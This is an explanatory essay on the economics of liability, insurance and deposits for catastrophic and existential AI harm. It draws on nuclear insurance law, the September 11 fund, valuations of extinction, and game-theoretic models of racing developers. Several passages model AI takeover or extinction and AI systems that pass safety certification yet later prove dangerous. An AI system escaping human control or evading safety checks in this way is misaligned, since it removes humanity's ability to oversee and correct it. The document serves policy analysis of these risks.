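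To be sure of paying, the insurer would need about $10 billion instead of $130 million. If investors want a 5% annual return on that money, the insurer has to collect about $500 million a year on top of the $100 million for expected claims, and each clinic's premium rises from a little over $10,000 to about $60,000. Signing up more clinics doesn't help, because they would all have the same accident. Insurers can spread the risk by selling parts of it to other insurers around the world, as they do with hurricanes. They can also limit how many customers of one model they cover, if they know which model each customer uses.

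Even if American property and casualty insurers spent their entire surplus on one AI disaster, they could pay for only about 77,000 deaths. The nonprofits suing to halt frontier AI cite Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. In its prospectus, the company adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

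### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States met this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It added $500 million of government cover and limited liability to the total of $560 million. Later amendments replaced the government's share with money from the industry. There are now two layers:

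1. **Private insurance.** The operator of each large nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of cover.
2. **A levy on every reactor.** If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, this comes to about $15.8 billion.

The total is about $16.3 billion, and nobody in the industry owes the victims anything beyond that. If damages exceed the total, Congress will consider under the Act what else is needed to compensate the public, but the Act sets no money aside for this.

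The cover also pays for damages that the operator's suppliers owe, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a valve was to blame. They also don't have to prove carelessness after a serious release of radiation. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That was well within the first layer, and the second layer has never paid anything.

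So the Act has compensated people for a small accident, and nobody knows how well it would handle a large one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the $16.3 billion would come to $1.6 million per death, or 11% of the value of a statistical life (VSL), even if none of it went toward contaminated homes and farmland.

The second layer charges a careless operator no more per reactor than careful ones, which weakens it as a deterrent. In the 10,000-death example, an operator with one reactor would contribute $166 million to a harm of $142 billion, or about 0.1%. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a stronger reason for care than the levy. But the levy does give every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and presses weak ones to improve. They also feared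 stricter regulation and public hostility, so the levy was not their only reason.

There are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors, but some of the developers are very rich. Five companies that each pledged $166 million would raise only $830 million. If each pledged $10 billion, they would have $50 billion, enough to cover damages for about 3,500 deaths. They would also have good reason to inspect one another, though competitors that guard their methods closely might not want to allow it. A levy based on each developer's safety record would reward care better than a flat one, but someone would have to judge those records.

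### The September 11 fund

Price-Anderson sets out in advance who will pay, but for the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress had to decide eleven days afterwards. The airlines whose planes the hijackers had crashed faced claims that could have bankrupted them, so Congress limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. It also offered the victims' families money from the Treasury if they gave up the right to sue the airlines.

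Posner and Sunstein report that 2,878 families, about 97% of those eligible, received awards averaging just over $2 million, for a total of about $6 billion. The rules set a starting minimum of $300,000 for a victim who was single and allowed more than $3 million only in unusual circumstances. The fund then subtracted life insurance and some other benefits, which helps explain why the smallest award was $250,000.

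The fund worked well as compensation. Families didn't have to prove that an airline had been careless or wait for years of appeals, and the fund finished in less than three years. Critics complained that the awards varied too much and also that they varied too little. The average award was about a third of the $6 million that the Environmental Protection Agency then used as the value of a life, but a family seeking damages from a bankrupt airline might have received much less.

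The rescue did nothing to deter, because the hijackers were dead and taxpayers paid the $6 billion, not the companies that might have stopped them by fitting stronger cockpit doors or searching passengers better. It may even have weakened deterrence for the next disaster by giving other important industries a reason to expect the same treatment. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the way the prospect of a government bailout makes a company less careful. An AI developer that supplies hospitals, banks and the army might reasonably expect a bailout.

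Congress could have recovered some of the money from the airlines later, for instance through a charge on tickets. Like the nuclear levy, that would have spread the cost across the industry without singling out whoever had been careless. To deter carelessness, a fund has to charge companies before a disaster for the risks they take, as Trout proposed with his fee for training runs.

A large enough disaster could strain this kind of fund too. On the same terms, 10,000 deaths would cost taxpayers about $21 billion, which the federal government could easily borrow. A million deaths would cost about $2.1 trillion, or roughly 30% of annual federal spending, at a time when the economy might also be wrecked.

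## Irreversible harm and the case where nobody can sue

After a million deaths, families could still sue, courts could hear their claims, and a government could borrow. Human extinction, or a disaster that destroyed the legal system, would leave nobody able to collect damages, so the prospect of paying them would not be a deterrent. Weil told AXRP that such harms are "practically non-compensable".

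Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees could spend $50 million on a safeguard that removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction. The safeguard wouldn't reduce the damages the developer expects to pay for extinction, which are already zero because nobody would be left to sue. The developer's own employees would die too, which gives it some reason for care. But at $14.2 million a life, their deaths add only $710,000 to its expected loss, so the safeguard isn't worth its price to the developer.

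Even if a court survived, it might have little or nothing to award, because American damages for a death mostly cover the survivors' losses. This means damages per death can fall as a disaster grows. If a mother dies, her husband and children can claim for her lost support, but if they die with her, only more distant relatives remain, and they have usually lost less. Johnson suggested, not entirely seriously, that damages for a quick end of the world might therefore be zero.

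### Losses that belong to nobody

Some permanent harms give no person a claim, even when the courts still function and the company can pay. Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant releases a toxin into a lake and wipes out a species of fish that nobody owned or caught. American law partly fills this gap by letting governments sue polluters as trustees for natural resources. But the damages are mainly meant to pay for restoration, and nobody can restore an extinct species.

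People could also lose control over their own future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a definition of existential risk that includes outcomes in which humans survive but remain stuck in a drastically worse condition. If people gradually handed their decisions to AI systems and could never take them back, a citizen might still be able to sue, but she would struggle to show that one developer had cost her a specific sum.

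The largest group without a claim is the people who don't exist yet. Someone born into a damaged world 50 years from now can't sue today, and the developer may have shut down by the time she can. Even if it survives, a developer that discounts future costs at 5% a year would treat a $14.2 million award due in 50 years as a cost of about $1.2 million today. People who are never born because humanity has died out will never have a claim.

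A court could let somebody represent future people. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue on behalf of later generations to cancel logging licences. If the children had asked for damages instead, the court would have had to decide how many future people to count and who should hold their money.

### Multiplying one life by everyone

The obvious way to price extinction is to multiply the value of a life by the number of people alive. Johnson did this for the collider case in 2009, using $5 million a life and six billion people, and got $30 quadrillion ($30,000 trillion).

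He was criticising a much lower figure from Richard Posner, a federal judge and the father of Eric Posner, Sunstein's co-author. Richard Posner valued each life at $50,000, which came to $300 trillion, then doubled the total to $600 trillion as a rough allowance for future people. He chose such a low value because he thought people demand disproportionately little money for bearing a tiny risk, and perhaps none at all.

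Johnson replied that someone who dies from eating a contaminated peach is equally dead whether the odds were one in three or one in a billion. He thought that people who disregard tiny risks are irrational, and that Posner had built their mistake into his calculation. This objection is strong if the $600 trillion is meant to measure the harm, but weaker if it is only a guide to what people would pay to avoid a tiny risk. Even then, Posner had conjectured the $50,000 instead of measuring it.

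Small changes to such guesses can reverse a decision. Posner assessed an earlier collider on Long Island and found that it would lose society $100 million, after counting $500 million for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others he thought equally reasonable, $35,000 a life and somewhat larger research benefits. The collider then gained society $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling, but with it the gain is still about $950 million.)

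At today's value of $14.2 million a life, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people would be a loss of about $116 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of world output.

| What the estimate counts | Cost of extinction | Expected cost of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's wealth | $487 trillion | $487 million |
| Posner: $50,000 a life, doubled | $600 trillion | $600 million |
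| Johnson: $5 million a life | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $14.2 million a life, 8.2 billion people | $116 quadrillion | $116 billion |
| Johnson: $129,000 for each year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion |

The highest estimate is about eight billion times the lowest. Johnson also tried treating the loss as infinite. The expected cost is then zero if the risk is exactly zero and infinite otherwise.

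Researchers still use low figures for the value of human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) prices it at $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth. That is about $66,000 for each person alive, less than 0.5% of the value American regulators use for one death.

### Why the multiplication fails

The value of a statistical life is based on how people value small risks of death, so the $116 quadrillion figure is meaningful only when multiplied by a small probability. A 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction exposes each of 8.2 billion people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At the American value of a statistical life, each would pay $142 to remove that risk, or about $1.16 trillion altogether, which is about 1% of a year's world output. This doesn't imply that anybody would accept certain extinction for 100,000 times as much.

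Most of those people also aren't American. World output is about $14,000 a person, compared with about $86,000 in the United States. If the value people place on safety rises in proportion to income, the worldwide average is about $2.3 million a life, and the total falls from $116 quadrillion to about $19 quadrillion. It falls because poorer people have less money to spend on avoiding death, even though dying is no smaller a loss to them.

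Wealth also limits what anyone can pay. The American figure implies that each person would pay $1.42 million to remove a 10% risk of death, but the world's wealth averages about $59,000 a person. People could pledge future earnings too, but most could never reach $1.42 million. The amount they might demand before letting someone else impose the risk on them has no such limit.

These three problems mostly make the total higher than what people would pay. But the total also leaves out some losses. A welder who takes a dangerous job expects his children and his town to survive even if he dies. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner similarly argue that having children can partly offset the prospect of one's own death, but not the prospect of everyone's. Wage studies therefore can't show how much extra people would pay to prevent extinction.

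The total also omits future people, and including them can outweigh every other loss. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) says about 100 billion humans have lived so far and cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of them. If each counted even slightly, almost any precaution would be worth its cost. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by such enormous lost value depends on ethical assumptions most people don't share. A court would have no legal basis for choosing between counting all those people and counting none.

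### What people would give up for a smaller risk

Economists can avoid pricing extinction itself by asking how much people should give up now to make it less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the Covid-19 pandemic as his benchmark. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. His main calculation makes these assumptions:

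- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If he also counts one future generation as large as the present population, the figure rises to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026) calculates that this is more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

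The figure of 15.8% of GDP looks too high for Jones's own assumptions. He puts GDP at about $85,000 a person, so ten years of this spending would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare this benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

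Jones's approach is still useful for working out how much safety spending would have to reduce the risk of extinction. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. Five percent is at the low end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

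### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge. If AI takes over, growth is 30% a year, but there is a chance that everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts future well-being at 3% a year.

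The answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with θ (theta). When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
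| 2 | 0.001% |

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier model by Jones. In that model, explosive growth was worth a risk of extinction only if θ was close to 1 or people expected AI to greatly lengthen their lives.

The 0.28% also depends on where the model puts the minimum needed to survive. For θ = 1.5, the formula is:

**Well-being = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C)**

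Here C is consumption as a multiple of that minimum, and well-being can never exceed 2. The published results imply that C is about 47,000 today, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. Her well-being is already within half a percent of the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing to it. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, C would be 47, and the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at about 9%.

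Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance that AI causes immediate extinction. But at 30% growth, consumption would multiply by eight in about seven years, so people would then live as well as they do now even after giving up that share.

Estimates like these could help a government set a safety budget or a fee, but they don't change what a developer expects to pay. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that the danger will arrive even if it slows down, so it may as well stay in the race.

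### Collecting the money first

Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so the money has to be paid beforehand, possibly to the people at risk. Readers of the LessWrong essay *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* doubted that officials could set the right price. A comment there cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, that risk means each person would be owed about $54,000, and the total would be about nine tenths of the world's wealth. The comment instead values the world at twenty years of output, which reduces the payment to about $1,100 a person.

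A deposit would let a careful developer get its money back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rivals racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. The winner takes the whole prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each rival $2 trillion. In billions of dollars, each rival's expected result is:

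- **If it deploys first:** (0.9 × 200) − (0.1 × 2,000) − 100 = **−120**
- **If the other deploys first:** −(0.1 × 2,000) = **−200**

Both rivals would be better off if nobody deployed, because each would then lose nothing. But a rival that expects the other to deploy will try to go first, since losing $120 billion is better than losing $200 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $200 billion whichever rival goes first, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, each rival would still prefer to go first. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region".

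A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 90%, it expects going first to cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to it. This incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe.

Tan would require the developer to place money with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before deployment. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money, whether or not a disaster followed, so the rule could be enforced while courts still existed. The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil proposed pay out after a disaster, which would be no use after extinction.

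Only the developer that deploys can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan's formula, for a race in which the winner takes everything, is:

**Smallest prize worth racing for = (cost of deployment + chance of catastrophe × deposit) ÷ chance that the system is safe**

| Deposit | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $100 billion | $122 billion |
| $800 billion | $200 billion |
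| $4 trillion | $556 billion |

A deposit above $800 billion would stop the race for the $200 billion prize. With the $4 trillion deposit, which equals both rivals' combined losses, they would race only when deployment benefits them jointly. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a deposit against extinction, and even $4 trillion leaves out the losses of everyone except the two rivals. A deposit covering all 8.2 billion lives at $14.2 million each would be more than 200 times the world's wealth.

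Smaller deposits still help, although the table shows that a $100 billion deposit achieves little. Sharing the prize could do more. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, going first would be worth −$165 billion and going second −$155 billion, so each rival would rather wait. Tan recommends combining deposits with prize sharing.

He doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by itself, because learning that a catastrophe could be worse changes both lines equally. A smaller disaster would help if it led governments to change what the developer pays. The punitive damages Weil proposed for warning accidents would do this, if courts awarded them.

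### Who decides that a system is safe?

Tan's deposit depends on a certifier that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Under his rule, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses its deposit, but in his formula it loses the deposit only when the system is unsafe. The rule and the formula match only if the certifier passes every safe system and fails every unsafe one.

This greatly changes the size of the deposit needed. A developer that has no certificate, and knows it will lose the deposit if it deploys, would give up the $200 billion race for any deposit above $80 billion, a tenth of the figure in the table. If a developer had to commit before hearing the certifier's verdict, and the certifier wrongly passed half of all unsafe systems, the developer would expect to lose the deposit only 5% of the time, so the deposit would have to exceed $1.6 trillion.

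A mistaken certificate does the most damage when the risk is extinction, because the developer gets its deposit back and the dangerous system goes into use. Tan argues that smaller disasters and extinction would come from the same failure, so certification would reduce both risks. But some systems might pass the tests and still prove dangerous. Growiec and Prettner consider systems that begin with good goals and cause extinction 50 years later. Holding a $100 billion deposit for 50 years would cost a safe developer $5 billion a year in lost earnings, assuming a 5% return.

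If certification did work, a government could ban uncertified systems. The deposit would still have an advantage over a fine, because the government would already hold the money and the developer couldn't avoid paying by going bankrupt. But Tan's main example is a race between the United States and China, and no regulator has authority over both. If only the American developer had to post a deposit, its Chinese rival would have as much reason as before to deploy first.
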